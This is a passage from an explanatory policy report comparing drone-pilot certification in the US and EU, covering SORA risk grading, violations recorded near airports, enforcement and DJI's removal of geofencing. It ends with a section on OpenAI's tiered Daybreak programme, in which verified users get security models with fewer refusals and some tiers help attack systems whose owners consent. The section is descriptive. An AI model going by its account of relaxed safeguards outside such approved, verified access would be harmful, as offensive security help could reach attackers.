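Those operators also had no clear way to move from their waivers to the new system, even though the FAA planned to stop issuing new Part 107 waivers for out-of-sight flights. Trade associations asked for a streamlined path that would recognise a good safety record. Without one, the operators with the best evidence of competence would have to start again alongside newcomers. Zoldi reports in *The Delta Between Approved BVLOS Operations and FAA NPRM* that experts warned some flights the FAA already allows would exceed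 the proposed limits.

AUVSI's *Unlocking Routine BVLOS Operations* nevertheless supports giving the certificate holder more responsibility, because companies could then design training to suit their missions. The association represents many of the companies that would gain this freedom.

### A separate check on trustworthiness

Supervisors, coordinators and some other staff would have to pass a TSA security assessment. Depending on the role, this could include watchlist, immigration and fingerprint-based criminal record checks. Delivery companies would also need a TSA-approved security programme, and all operators would have to protect their facilities and computer networks from intruders.

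Under the proposal, the operator would be responsible for its staff's skill, the FAA would supervise the operator, and the TSA would decide whether individuals posed a security threat, regardless of their flying ability. This division is sensible because a skilled employee could deliberately do serious damage with a drone that can carry hundreds of pounds.

The FAA and the TSA propose a background check for drone staff instead of an exam like the one for the AI driver's licence, which had no background check. A criminal-record search can miss a person who has never been caught, or whose plans have changed since the check. The proposal therefore also requires records of each flight's purpose, path and assigned staff, which would help investigators after an incident.

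### Who gives way

The biggest dispute was over when drones must yield to other aircraft. Under Part 107, they must always yield. The proposal would give a Part 108 drone the right of way in many places over a crewed aircraft that does not broadcast its position. According to the FAA's *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations* (2026), drones would still yield to aircraft that transmit through ADS-B or an approved alternative, and to those taking off from or landing at an airport or heliport. They would also yield in the controlled airspace around busier airports and over the most densely populated areas.

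A drone that relies on radio signals cannot detect an aircraft that isn't transmitting, so either the drone needs better sensors or the aircraft needs a transmitter. The FAA had considered requiring ADS-B on all crewed aircraft below 500 feet but decided against it because of the cost. Its proposal gave pilots of these aircraft a reason to buy equipment without requiring them to.

Under the proposed rule, the pilot of a crop duster without a transmitter would have to give way to a small drone that the pilot might not be able to see. The National Agricultural Aviation Association, which represents crop-dusting pilots, argued in *FAA Releases Proposed Rule for Drone BVLOS Operations* (2025) that many of the provisions "severely endanger low-altitude crewed aircraft". More than half of the roughly 3,100 public comments discussed the right of way, and many commenters said that rules that changed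 from place to place would confuse pilots.

Others supported wider use of transmitters, and some wanted them to be compulsory at low altitude. A smaller group thought drone operators should bear more of the burden and fit sensors that can detect aircraft that aren't transmitting. Drone companies replied that such sensors were expensive and unproven. The sensors also add weight, which makes a collision more dangerous.

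The FAA had already recognised part of the problem. In 2022 its advisory committee recommended that aircraft without transmitters should yield to drones. The agency told GAO that this overlooked low-flying aircraft without transmitters, and police and defence flights allowed to switch theirs off. The list of exceptions in the 2025 proposal mentions neither group. The FAA hoped that manufacturers would produce a cheap portable transmitter for aircraft without one.

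On 28 January 2026 the FAA reopened the comment period for 14 days, limited to this subject. It asked which devices already existed, how quickly others could reach the market, and whether they could warn a pilot when they stopped working. The proposal depends on pilots being able to buy such a device. The FAA had earlier written a standard for a simpler beacon, but no manufacturer had made one, partly because of the cost. In 2024 tests of portable ADS-B devices, the device's position in the cockpit, the direction it faced and the structure of the aircraft could weaken the signal.

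Better training for drone staff would not settle this dispute, because even an excellent coordinator may have no warning of a glider that transmits nothing. Her competence matters less here than the equipment on the drone and the glider.

### The final rule

Congress had ordered the FAA to publish a proposal by September 2024 and a final rule within 16 months of that publication. The FAA published the proposal almost 11 months late, so the deadline for the final rule became 7 December 2026. *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reported on 3 December that the final rule was still under review at the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, the White House office that examines major regulations. The review had begun on 10 July.

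The final rule may change the right-of-way provisions or add a path for waiver holders. Until the FAA publishes it, the agency will keep accepting applications for waivers and exemptions, and operators who want to fly out of sight must still justify each operation separately.

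## The European Union: permission based on the risk of the flight

The European Union already has general rules for drone flights out of the pilot's sight, while the FAA is still trying to finish its own. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2019) has applied since 31 December 2020. Under the regulation, officials look first at the flight, particularly the danger it poses to people on the ground and in other aircraft. That assessment determines how much the pilot has to prove. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) writes the detailed guidance, and each country's aviation authority grants the permissions.

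The Regulation sorts flights into three categories. Open flights need no permission beforehand. The drone must weigh less than 25 kg, generally stay in sight, and keep within 120 metres of the ground and away from crowds. It must not carry dangerous goods or drop anything. A flight that breaks one of these limits normally falls into the specific category, and the operator must get an authorisation or file a declaration. The operator is the person or organisation responsible for the flight, and may also be the pilot. The certified category includes flights that carry passengers, and its rules resemble those for ordinary aircraft. Authorities certify the drone and the operator, and license the pilot where necessary. National officials can also move a flight up to this category if they think the risk cannot be controlled without certification.

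### Two exams in the open category

The pilot of a drone under 250 grams only has to know the manufacturer's instructions. To fly most heavier drones, she must take an online course and pass an online exam of 40 multiple-choice questions on nine subjects, including airspace restrictions, privacy and insurance. The pass mark is 75%. She may then fly at least 150 metres from residential, commercial, industrial and recreational areas, in places where she does not expect to endanger anyone. With a light drone that meets an EU product standard, she may also fly in built-up areas, as long as she does not expect to pass over bystanders.

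A second exam lets her take a somewhat heavier drone closer to people. She must stay at least 30 metres from bystanders, or five if the drone's low-speed mode is on and she has assessed the weather and the surroundings. To qualify, she practises on her own in an empty area, declares that she has done so, and answers at least 30 more questions on weather, flight performance and ways to protect people on the ground.

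Nobody watches her fly at any point. A Canadian pilot needs a flight review before working near people, but a European one can fly five metres from a stranger after two written exams and some practice that no one has checked. The low-speed mode and the product standard partly make up for this by limiting the damage a clumsy pilot can do. Europe is stricter about renewal. Both European qualifications last five years, and a pilot who lets hers lapse must pass the exam again.

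EASA wants to bring more pilots into this system. DroneXL (2026) reported in June on a draft that would lower the weight threshold for registration, training and Remote ID to 100 grams. Remote ID is a signal from the drone that lets people nearby identify it. Most operators of lighter drones with cameras already have to register, so the draft would mainly add the training and Remote ID requirements for them.

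### Declaring a flight or applying for one

Outside the open category, the least demanding route is a standard scenario, a type of flight for which the Regulation lists every safeguard in advance. The operator declares that it will follow the list. Officials check only that the declaration is complete and confirm receipt, and the operator can then start flying. The declaration is valid for two years.

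One standard scenario covers flights within the pilot's sight over a controlled area in a town, such as a fenced-off building site. The drone must meet a particular product standard, fly below 120 metres and travel at less than five metres per second unless it is on a tether. The operator adds a margin of at least ten metres around the planned flight area, then a safety buffer that grows with flight height and drone weight. At 120 metres, the buffer is 25 metres for a drone of up to 10 kg and 60 metres for a heavier one. The operator must brief everyone inside the controlled area, and they must agree to take part.

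The pilot must pass the first open-category exam and a further exam of at least 40 questions, or at least 30 if she already has the second open-category qualification. She must also complete practical training that ends in an assessment. Either a training body recognised by the national authority or the operator she works for can assess her, though the operator must have declared that it meets the requirements for trainers. This conflict of interest is stronger than the one with Canada's flight schools, because the employer may be judging its own staff.

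For some other common flights, EASA has published predefined risk assessments. An operator that uses one still applies for an authorisation, but most of the analysis is already done. Other operators must assess the risk of the flight themselves and send the national authority the assessment, a list of proposed safeguards and, for riskier or more complex flights, an operations manual. Officials must grant the authorisation if they find the safeguards adequate, and must give reasons if they refuse.

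An authorisation sets out where the operator may fly, under what limits, and what competence its pilots need. The Regulation lists eight minimum abilities for pilots in the specific category, including handling emergencies, managing workload, keeping track of the situation and handing over control. A written exam cannot measure most of these, so the Regulation requires training built around them instead. Operators cannot transfer an authorisation, so a pilot who changes employer cannot take it with her. The same is true of an American waiver.

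### How SORA grades a flight

The full assessment usually uses the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA), a method developed by an international group of aviation regulators. EASA's *Regular update of the AMC and GM* introduced the latest version, 2.5, into the European guidance. EASA's *Acceptable Means of Compliance and Guidance Material to Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2025) contains the method.

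SORA starts from EASA's safety targets. Drones should kill fewer than one uninvolved person on the ground per million flight hours. They should also have fewer than one mid-air collision per ten million hours where pilots mostly avoid each other by sight, and no more than one per billion hours where air traffic controllers keep aircraft apart. EASA chose these figures to match the risk that crewed aviation poses to third parties.

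SORA is therefore a detailed version of performance-based approval. Unlike the FAA's waiver process, it gives most safeguards a score.

The method has ten steps. The operator first describes the flight, then assesses the risk to people on the ground (steps 2 and 3) and to other aircraft (steps 4 to 6). Step 7 combines the two risks into a specific assurance and integrity level (SAIL) from I to VI. Step 8 covers the possibility that the drone leaves its planned area, step 9 lists the safety objectives for the SAIL, and in step 10 the operator assembles the evidence.

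EASA advises operators to show the national authority their results after step 9, before they spend money on the evidence. This would have helped the American operator who told GAO that getting a waiver was trial and error. But officials can't always give a formal answer at that stage.

### Ground risk in a worked example

Suppose a company wants to survey farmland and villages with a 20 kg drone that is 2.5 metres across and can fly at 30 metres per second (108 km/h). The pilot will not be able to see it. The most densely populated part of the route has about 300 people per square kilometre, which EASA would describe as an area of homes and small businesses on large plots.

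The intrinsic ground risk class runs from 1 to 10 and depends on the drone's size, its top speed and how densely populated the land below is. In the table that sets the class, this drone falls in the column for drones of up to three metres and 35 metres per second. Over land with fewer than 500 people per square kilometre, it is in class 5. It would be in class 4 over land with fewer than 50 people per square kilometre, and class 6 over a suburb with a few thousand. Flying slowly or mostly over empty land would not lower the class, because the table uses the drone's top speed and the most crowded stretch of its route.

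A rough calculation from EASA's figures shows where the class comes from. EASA assumes that a crashing drone of this size endangers 65 square metres and that most impacts are fatal. With 300 people per square kilometre, that area contains 0.0195 people on average, so about one crash in 50 would kill someone. If every loss of control ended in a crash, the drone could go out of control about once in 20,000 hours without exceeding one death per million hours. The classes round such results to roughly tenfold steps.

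In step 3, the operator can lower the class by adding safeguards. Each one-point reduction represents a cut in risk of about 90%.

- Sheltering takes off one point if most people below are inside buildings, or two if the operator also flies at times when even fewer people are outdoors.
- Restrictions on time and place, such as crossing a market square when it is empty, take off one or two.
- Watching the ground and steering around people takes off one.
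- Softening the impact, for example with a parachute, takes off one or two.

The company claims a one-point reduction for sheltering, which lowers the ground risk class from 5 to 4. EASA cites research that people spend at most a tenth of their time outdoors, and it expects drones under 25 kg not to break through ordinary buildings. If 30 of the 300 people are outside, the drone can lose control ten times as often for the same number of deaths.

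The company declares all this without having to prove it. It states that the vast majority of people in the area will be inside buildings, that the drone weighs less than 25 kg, and that it will not fly over large outdoor gatherings. The tenth is an average over the year, so many more people may be in their gardens on a warm Saturday. EASA accepts this because its target is also an average over many flights.

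### Air risk and the resulting level

The air risk class runs from a, where crewed aircraft are almost never present, to d, where they are common. The company's flight is in class b, where an encounter is unlikely but still possible. Operators can lower the class by flying at quieter times or within tighter boundaries. If the pilot or a chain of observers can see the surrounding sky, the class drops by one, but never to class a.

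The company uses no observers, so it needs a system that helps the pilot detect other aircraft. In class b, this system can be simpler than the equipment used in crewed aviation. At low altitude, a drone usually avoids a collision by descending quickly to a height where crewed aircraft do not fly.

The operator then reads the SAIL from this table.

| Air risk class | Ground risk 1 or 2 | Ground risk 3 | Ground risk 4 | Ground risk 5 | Ground risk 6 | Ground risk 7 |
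|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | I | II | III | IV | V | VI |
| b | II | II | III | IV | V | VI |
| c | IV | IV | IV | IV | V | VI |
| d | VI | VI | VI | VI | VI | VI |

The company's flight is SAIL IV without sheltering and SAIL III with it. In busier airspace of class c, the flight would be SAIL IV either way, because sheltering people on the ground does not protect the pilot of a light aircraft. A flight with a ground risk class above 7 falls outside SORA and into the certified category.

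Step 8 covers the possibility that the drone flies away. EASA calculates how far it could travel in three minutes at top speed, which is 5.4 km for this drone. In EASA's example of a drone of the same size and speed at SAIL III, the lowest standard of containment is enough if the surrounding area averages fewer than 50,000 people per square kilometre and there is no gathering of more than 40,000 people within a kilometre of the flight.

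### Proof that rises with the level

SORA has 17 safety objectives covering the organisation, the drone's design and maintenance, the crew, the procedures, and conditions such as bad weather. For each objective, the SAIL determines whether the operator must meet a low, medium or high standard or does not have to prove compliance.

EASA calls this standard robustness. It combines integrity, which is how well a safeguard works, with assurance, which is how certain it is that the safeguard works. The lower of the two sets the level of robustness, so a very good training course with no evidence behind it still has low robustness. In general, an operator reaches low assurance by declaring that it meets the objective, and medium assurance by also providing supporting evidence. For high assurance, the national authority, or a body it has chosen, checks the claim.

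Moving from SAIL IV to SAIL III eases ten of the 17 objectives. The biggest change concerns the drone's design. At SAIL IV, the manufacturer has to apply to EASA for a design review and report, while at SAIL III the national authority may accept the manufacturer's own statement. A declaration about buildings can therefore spare the company a review that only the manufacturer can apply for.

The crew's training stays at medium at both levels. The company must keep an up-to-date syllabus and provide theoretical and practical training that covers:

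- the rules, airspace, weather, navigation and human limits;
- the drone itself and the company's procedures;
- control of the drone in normal, abnormal and emergency situations.

The syllabus must set the crew's required skill level and how often they retrain. The crew learn to work as a team and share tasks under stress, and the company must set their working and rest hours. Under the Regulation, training required by an authorisation must involve a body the national authority has chosen, but the authority itself does not have to test the company's pilots.

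Officials or a body they choose verify the crew's competence only at SAIL V and VI. Those are also the only levels at which the crew must prove that they are medically fit, a standard that Canada considered for all pilots who fly out of sight and then dropped. The required subjects are the same from SAIL I to SAIL VI, and only the strength of the proof changes.

If the company added a parachute that cut the risk of a fatal impact by 90%, the ground risk class would fall to 3 and the flight would be SAIL II. The company would then only need to declare that it had trained its crew and have evidence available.

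| | No safeguard claimed | Sheltering | Sheltering and a parachute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground risk class | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Air risk class | b | b | b |
| SAIL | IV | III | II |
| Who vouches for the drone's design | EASA | The manufacturer, if the national authority agrees | The manufacturer, if the national authority agrees |
| Proof that the operator is competent | High | Medium | Low |
| Proof of crew training | Medium | Medium | Low |

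Under SORA, equipment can thus substitute for proof of skill. This is reasonable for accidents, since a parachute that opens automatically works equally well however skilled the pilot is. It also lets operators choose whether to spend on hardware or training.

Operators can also sometimes replace paperwork with experience. At SAIL III, officials or a body they choose must normally validate an operator's flight procedures, which is a tougher check than the one on its crew. EASA instead accepts about 3,000 test hours flown under those procedures as proof, if they cover the full range of conditions the operator plans for.

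All of this concerns accidents, and EASA excludes security from SORA. On security, the applicant only has to confirm that the flight complies with national and EU rules. Officials reviewing an application don't have to ask whether the operator might want to do harm, so someone planning an attack could qualify, as in Canada.

### Operators that approve their own flights

An organisation that wants to fly many different missions can apply for a light UAS (unmanned aircraft system) operator certificate, which lets it approve its own flights within limits that the national authority sets. The certificate is optional, and EASA's *Light UAS operator certificate (LUC)* (2019) presents it as an alternative to authorisations and declarations. Wieczorek and Morier's *Want to Operate In Europe?* suggests that it may be the most powerful credential available to operators under the European rules.

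Only organisations can apply, and the authority must first be satisfied with them. Applicants need a manager with authority over safety, a process for finding and reducing hazards, a system for reporting and investigating incidents, and a manual that describes how they work. They also need an independent person within the organisation to monitor whether it follows the rules and report problems to the manager.

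Authorities give holders different privileges depending on the organisation's "level of maturity", according to EASA's *What is a LUC?*. High Eye, a drone company in the Dutch city of Dordrecht, announced in AviationPros' *High Eye Achieves Light UAS Operator Certificate (LUC) SAIL II* (2025) that it could now authorise its own missions. Its certificate only covers missions up to SAIL II, so High Eye could not approve the survey flight in the example without the parachute.

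The holder still has to assess the risk before a flight, unless a standard scenario covers it, but no longer has to wait for an official to read the assessment. It must keep the assessment and records of its staff's qualifications for at least three years. As with the proposed American operating certificate, employees of the company that profits from the flight decide whether it is safe enough.

Audits are the main protection against this. The Regulation requires each national authority to carry out inspections and to plan its audits according to the operator's risk, compliance record and safety performance. The holder must give inspectors access to its premises, drones, documents and data, including for subcontracted work. It needs approval before making significant changes to its safety system. The certificate has no expiry date, but the authority can limit, suspend or revoke it.

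The Regulation does not specify how often audits must take place. A well-staffed authority might audit every year and an understaffed one much less often, so the certificate's reliability depends on the authority that oversees it.

Certificate holders can also work abroad more easily. An operator with an ordinary authorisation must apply to the other country's authority and wait for it to confirm that the safeguards suit the new location. A certificate holder with the right privileges sends that authority a copy of its terms and says where it will fly.

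### How many operators use each route

EASA surveys the national authorities, and Dronedesk's *European drone operators in numbers* gives the results for November 2025 across 31 countries.

| | Number |
|---|---|
| Registered operators | 2,508,465 |
| Certificates for the first open-category exam | 1,961,483 |
| Certificates for the second open-category exam | 311,944 |
| Pilot certificates for standard scenarios | 100,444 |
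| Standard-scenario declarations | 6,628 |
| Active individual authorisations | 4,226 |
| Light UAS operator certificates | 40 |

There is about one active authorisation for every 600 registered operators, so nearly all operators fly in the open category. This ratio is a poor guide to the number of flights, since one authorisation can cover many flights in many places. Declarations grew by 69% in a year and authorisations by 16%. Part of the growth in declarations probably came from operators who had to switch, because declarations under the old national scenarios stopped being valid on 1 January 2026.

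Operator certificates are rare. Norway, Ireland and Malta issued 15 of the 40, though they have less than 2% of Europe's registered operators, and 14 countries issued none. Spain issued one, which Unmanned Airspace reports went to the company CATUAV. The certificates are probably rare largely because of the demands on the organisation's safety system, since few operators fly enough different missions to make the effort worthwhile.

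### Differences between countries

The same rules apply in France, Italy, the Czech Republic and Poland, but the number of active authorisations relative to registered operators differs widely. France and Italy had almost the same number of operators, about 183,000 and 185,000, but France had 606 active authorisations and Italy had 84. The Czech Republic had 529 for 90,000 operators, while Poland had 56 for 437,000.

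Some of the gap may come from operators choosing different routes. Poland had issued 19,265 pilot certificates for standard scenarios and the Czech Republic none, so Polish operators may be declaring flights that Czech operators apply for permission to make. This does not explain the gap between Italy and France, because Italy also had fewer of these certificates than France. Differences in industry and geography could also matter. The figures are consistent with national authorities treating similar applications differently, but they cannot prove it.

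The rules let national authorities choose the population maps that operators must use, accept extra safeguards, raise the air risk class above the one in EASA's chart, and ask for more evidence than SORA suggests. Malta's regulator issued High Eye's certificate. A company must register where it has its main place of business, which limits its ability to seek a more lenient authority, but a group with companies in several countries may have some choice.

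Operators also have little protection against delay. The Regulation requires authorities to decide "without undue delay" but sets no limit in days, whereas the FAA aims for 90 days. An operator that crosses a border may have to wait for two authorities. The survey counts approvals but not refusals or waiting times, so it does not show which countries are slow.

EASA has mainly responded by standardising the work. Registration in one country counts in all of them, according to EASA's *Drone Operator Registration, Authorisations and Pilot Competency*. Standard scenarios remove the need for an application, and predefined assessments shorten it. EASA has also been testing a tool, eSORA, with the member states to "facilitate and harmonise operational approvals". It draws on a database of approved drones. A shared tool should help officials in different countries assign the same SAIL to the same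 flight. It will probably do less to help them agree on whether an operator's evidence is good enough, or to provide the staff to read it.

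## Drone flights outside the rules

Canadian certificates, American waivers and European authorisations bind only the people who apply for them. Someone who skips the exam can still buy a drone and fly it beside an airport, and the regulator will probably never hear about it unless a witness reports the flight or a sensor detects it. American researchers have set up such sensors and found that drones near airports often break the rules. Their data do not show which pilots held a certificate.

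### What sensors near airports recorded

The FAA divides the controlled airspace around many airports into grid squares, each with a maximum height for drones. Pilots can request permission to fly in a square through an automated system called LAANC. Researchers can therefore compare detected flights with the height limits and approvals.

Embry-Riddle's *Most Drones in Controlled Airspace Lack FAA Approval* describes an early attempt to match drone flights to approvals. Researchers detected 271 flights near Daytona Beach, Florida, in August and September 2019 and could match only 19 (7%) to an approval.

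*Small Unmanned Aircraft System (sUAS) Traffic Analysis* (2025) is a larger study by ASSURE, a group of universities that researches drones for the FAA. From October 2023 to September 2024, the team used sensors to collect the Remote ID signals that most drones in the United States must broadcast. These signals identify the drone and give its position, its height, and the location of the pilot or the take-off point. The team checked flights around three airports against the FAA's grid.

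| | Columbus, Indiana | Daytona Beach, Florida | Terre Haute, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flights detected inside the grid | 409 | 335 | 376 |
| Flights above the height limit | 218 (53%) | 161 (48%) | 99 (26%) |
| Flights matched to a LAANC approval | 19% | 53% | 32% |

The last row overstates the number of unauthorised flights, because operators can also get permission in ways that LAANC does not record. Embry-Riddle's campus, for example, is next to the Daytona Beach airfield, and the university holds its own FAA waivers. The height figures are stronger evidence of violations, but some of the smaller ones may be measurement errors, because the FAA allows Remote ID altitudes to be wrong by up to 150 feet.

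The researchers had height data for 6,037 flights across all their sites. The most common peak height was between 350 and 400 feet. That band had 1,441 flights, more than twice as many as any other 50-foot band. Many pilots apparently knew the general 400-foot limit and stayed just under it. But 573 flights peaked between 400 and 500 feet, and 781 went higher, into airspace that small planes and helicopters routinely use. A few of these were probably legal, since pilots may fly higher close to a tall building.

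The sensors could not detect drones that broadcast nothing, so the data omit pilots who ignored both Remote ID and the height limits, and the true rate of violations is probably higher. ASSURE's *sUAS Traffic Analysis*, a first-year summary of the same project, concluded that most flights near airports followed the rules. It used different sensors, which detected only DJI drones, and the project's final figures are much less reassuring.

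Some pilots may not know they are causing a danger. Every flight the team detected within half a nautical mile of a landing site was near a heliport, and standard aviation charts do not show heliports. At one Daytona Beach hospital, a pilot could get LAANC approval to fly up to 100 feet above the main helicopter pad, and studying for an exam would not have taught her about the danger. ASSURE wants future tests to cover how to find and recognise heliports.

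### Registration and Remote ID

Unmanned Airspace's *DJI drones account for more than 96% of US operations* gives the FAA's totals for November 2025 as 453,635 commercial registrations, 371,334 recreational registrations and 481,760 certified pilots. The FAA had also recorded 1,226,168 certificates for TRUST, the basic safety test for hobbyists, or more than three for every recreational registration. The difference is weak evidence of rule-breaking, because hobbyists do not have to register drones of 250 grams or less, and about a third of the drones whose weight ASSURE could determine were that light.

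Drone pilots had to comply with the Remote ID rule from September 2023, although the FAA held off on penalties until March 2024. By April 2025, only half of commercial registrations and 31% of recreational ones listed Remote ID equipment.

The FAA calls Remote ID a digital licence plate, but police could not look up a drone's owner themselves. According to GAO's *Drones* (2024), an officer who had a drone's number had to ask one of 25 FAA agents for the owner's name, and the agents typically replied within 48 hours. Most flights that ASSURE detected lasted less than 35 minutes. All seven police agencies that GAO asked about the process said it would significantly delay their response. The FAA and the Department of Homeland Security were building software to speed it up, but had no timetable.

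An officer can sometimes find the pilot without knowing the owner's name, because the signal shows where the pilot is or where the drone took off, and some phones can receive it. But the officer has to be within range, which the company that supplied ASSURE's sensors estimates at about three nautical miles in cities and seven in the countryside. The officer also has to know that the signal exists, and GAO found that tribal, state and local police knew little about it.

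### Fines and suspensions

The FAA can fine drone operators up to $75,000 per violation. In its summary of enforcement in 2025, the FAA (2026) listed fines for 18 operations, ranging from $1,771 to $36,770, and action against the licences of eight pilots. The largest fine was for flying near emergency aircraft during a wildfire in April 2023, more than a year and a half before the penalty. One pilot lost their licence for flying in restricted airspace near Mar-a-Lago, President Trump's Florida home.

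The FAA announced 26 cases for the whole country, while ASSURE detected 478 flights above the height limit around three modest airports in about a year. The periods differ and some of the 478 flights may have had permission, but a pilot who flies too high has little reason to expect a penalty.

According to DroneXL (2026), none of the fined pilots held the Part 107 certificate or had registered the drone. This probably reflects how the FAA chooses penalties rather than better behavior by certified pilots. The FAA can suspend a pilot's certificate, but it must fine a pilot who doesn't have one. Eight certified pilots were also in trouble, and nobody knows how many flights each group made.

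The FAA has since become stricter. It used to resolve many cases informally when a careless pilot was willing to comply, but since January 2026 it must take legal action if a flight endangers the public, violates airspace restrictions or furthers another crime. In April it announced a faster process, called DETER, in the Federal Register (2026). DETER offers first-time offenders a much smaller fine or a shorter suspension if they accept within ten days, admit the violation and give up their right to appeal. The FAA planned to use it first at places and times with many drones, and its officials named the 2026 football World Cup as one occasion. Quicker penalties should deter more people, but only if the authorities can find the pilot.

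### The collision over Los Angeles

On 9 January 2025, a drone over Los Angeles hit a "Super Scooper", a water bomber that Canada had sent to help fight the Palisades fire. The damage put the aircraft out of service for a time. The drone's pilot, a business executive, had launched the small DJI Mini 3 Pro from the roof of a parking structure, according to AIN (2025), an aviation news outlet.

The pilot called his conduct "stupid and reckless" in a letter to the court, reported by the Californian television station KESQ (2025). He wrote that he had been curious about the damage and worried about a friend whose home was near the fire. He lost the signal and then contact with the drone, and suspected that his drone was involved only when he heard about the collision on the news.

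The Justice Department announced the plea agreement that same month in *Culver City Man Agrees to Plead Guilty to Recklessly Crashing Drone*. The charge was unsafe operation of an unmanned aircraft, a misdemeanour with a maximum sentence of one year. Courthouse News' *LA County man gets two weeks over drone crash* (2025) reports that in September the judge sentenced him to two weeks in prison, citing the need for deterrence. He also received home confinement and had to pay about $156,000 in fines and restitution.

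Better training might have helped the drone pilot plan for a lost signal. It is less clear that training would have stopped him from flying, since his worst decision was to fly towards a burning neighbourhood where aircraft were working. He does not seem to have wanted to hurt anyone, and the prospect of prison might have stopped him if he had thought about it. Software that blocked the drone from entering the area would have stopped him either way.

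### DJI replaces its flight blocks with warnings

DJI had built such limits into its drones for years. Its geofencing system used the drone's position to restrict or prevent flights in sensitive places, including around airports. On 13 January 2025, four days after the collision, the company ended these restrictions for most of its consumer and professional drones in the United States. It had made a similar change in the European Union in 2024. DJI (2025) renamed its no-fly areas "Enhanced Warning Zones". The app now shows the FAA's map data and warns the pilot, who can still choose to fly.

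DJI argued that operators should have control because they bear final responsibility under the rules. According to Engadget's *DJI will no longer block US users from flying drones*, DJI's head of global policy, Adam Welsh, added that Remote ID, which did not exist when the company introduced geofencing, gives authorities the tools to enforce the rules. Engadget called the change odd. DroneDJ's *No more automatic No-Fly Zones* (2025) stressed that pilots now carried full responsibility for violations.

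DJI's argument is weak because it relies on enforcement that barely existed. Half of commercial registrations listed no Remote ID equipment, and police had to wait two days for a name. ASSURE predicted more flights into airports, prisons and other protected places because DJI makes so many of the drones in use. DroneXL (2026) also criticised the loss of geofencing and noted that Remote ID adoption was incomplete.

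ASSURE's data contain a small sign that software limits work. DJI's app had a default height ceiling of 1,640 feet. Of the 6,037 flights, 51 peaked between 1,600 and 1,650 feet, compared with about ten in each of the 50-foot bands just below. These pilots flew far above the legal limit, and the software seems to have kept them from going higher.

It is unclear whether violations rose after January 2025. In a follow-up study with data up to November 2025, 58% of operations in the FAA's grid were above the height limit. This figure seems to count signals, not flights, so the comparable figure from the earlier study of three airports is 62% of signals rather than 43% of flights. The share of signals from above 500 feet fell from 9.9% to 5.3%. The two studies probably cover different sites, and neither figure measures flights over prisons or power stations, which geofencing was partly meant to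 prevent.

### Whether certificates prevent accidents

Regulators in three jurisdictions have built their systems on the plausible assumption that tested pilots crash less, but no published study appears to compare drone accident rates by certificate level.

Nobody counts all flights, so researchers cannot calculate accidents per flight. Remote ID does not help much because its signal does not show which rules the pilot is flying under, so ASSURE had to guess from the type of drone. The thermal and enterprise versions of DJI's Mavic 3, which mostly professionals buy, made disproportionately few flights above 500 feet, while several consumer models made disproportionately many. This may be because certified pilots are more careful, but it could equally be because companies have contracts to lose or because surveying work rarely requires much height.

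Drone flights for professional work can be unsafe too. In December 2023, a drone hit a sightseeing helicopter carrying three passengers about 200 feet above the ground near Daytona Beach. The drone's operator was allegedly filming for a construction company. The helicopter landed safely with about $60,000 of damage.

There is better evidence about granting permission in steps from road safety. Under graduated driver licensing, new drivers go through a restricted intermediate stage before they get a full licence. The systematic review *Graduated driver licensing for reducing motor vehicle crashes among young drivers* (Russell, Vandermeer and Hartling, 2022) concluded that this reduces crashes among young drivers, though by varying amounts. The 2011 version of the review covered 34 studies of 21 programmes in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Australia, and two analyses of more than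 40 American states. Crash rates fell in every jurisdiction and for every type of crash. PHLR, a public health law research programme, gives the median reduction among 16-year-olds as 15.5%.

Stronger programmes appeared to reduce deaths more. The reviewers could not say which components mattered most, so the evidence does not show that the tests caused the reduction. The restrictions may matter at least as much, since they keep beginners out of dangerous situations in the first months after getting a licence, which a Department for Transport evidence review in Britain calls the riskiest time. Canada's drone certificates also keep beginners away from the most dangerous flights, but they do not require a set period at each level, so a pilot can take the exams for all three levels as fast as she can study.

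The evidence from driving may also apply poorly to drones, because police can stop a teenager's car and check her licence, whereas a drone pilot can be half a mile away on a roof.

### What the rules assume about intent

The FAA's notice about DETER describes violations as "clueless, careless, and criminal". Exams can reduce clueless violations by teaching people rules they did not know, and penalties can reduce careless ones, but neither does much to stop someone who intends a crime and expects not to be caught.

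Apart from the American security checks, regulators consider a drone pilot's intent mainly after a violation. The FAA excludes cases involving weaponised drones, drug smuggling or harassment from DETER's reduced penalties, and prosecutors can bring other charges.

Justice Department officials also told GAO that Remote ID might help the FBI distinguish registered drones from unregistered ones that may be flying for a criminal purpose. That works only if nearly every honest pilot takes part. Because only 31% of recreational registrations list Remote ID, a drone that broadcasts nothing is far more likely to belong to a hobbyist than to a smuggler.

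## OpenAI's Daybreak: two tiers for security work

OpenAI's Daybreak programme withholds some computer security capabilities from accounts it has not approved. Daybreak Blue, the lower tier, gives approved users fewer refusals when they are defending systems. Daybreak Red adds models that will help attack a system whose owner has agreed to the attack. OpenAI checks who applicants are, how well they protect their accounts and, for organisations, what they plan to do. Its published requirements do not include a test of individual skill.

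### From a pilot to two tiers

The programme began on 5 February 2026 as Trusted Access for Cyber. OpenAI had put classifiers on GPT-5.3-Codex, then its most capable model for security work, and conceded in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) that these would sometimes get in the way of honest developers. Under the programme, individuals could verify their identity to face fewer blocks, and researchers who needed a more permissive model could request an invitation.

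OpenAI described the pilot as based on identity and trust, but it did look for evidence of skill when offering credits. In the same announcement, it offered $10 million in credits and sought teams with a proven record of finding and fixing vulnerabilities in open-source software and critical infrastructure.

In April the company expanded the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, and added higher tiers. The highest tier gave access to GPT-5.4-Cyber, which refused fewer requests and could analyse a compiled program without its source code. In *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), OpenAI said it did not want to decide arbitrarily who could defend themselves, and preferred "clear, objective criteria", such as identity checks, which it could automate over time. Willison's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) reports that users sent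 a photo of a government ID, which a company called Persona processed. A practical exam in security would be much harder to automate, and would probably need examiners, as Canada's flight reviews do.

OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) says that "access should scale with trust, validation, and safeguards". By May OpenAI had three access levels, the ones in the React example, and only a small group responsible for critical infrastructure had the highest, GPT-5.5-Cyber. In June OpenAI made GPT-5.5-Cyber more permissive and more capable. Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026) reports that the updated model scored 85.6% on CyberGym, a test of whether an agent can reproduce known vulnerabilities, compared with 81.8% for GPT-5.5.

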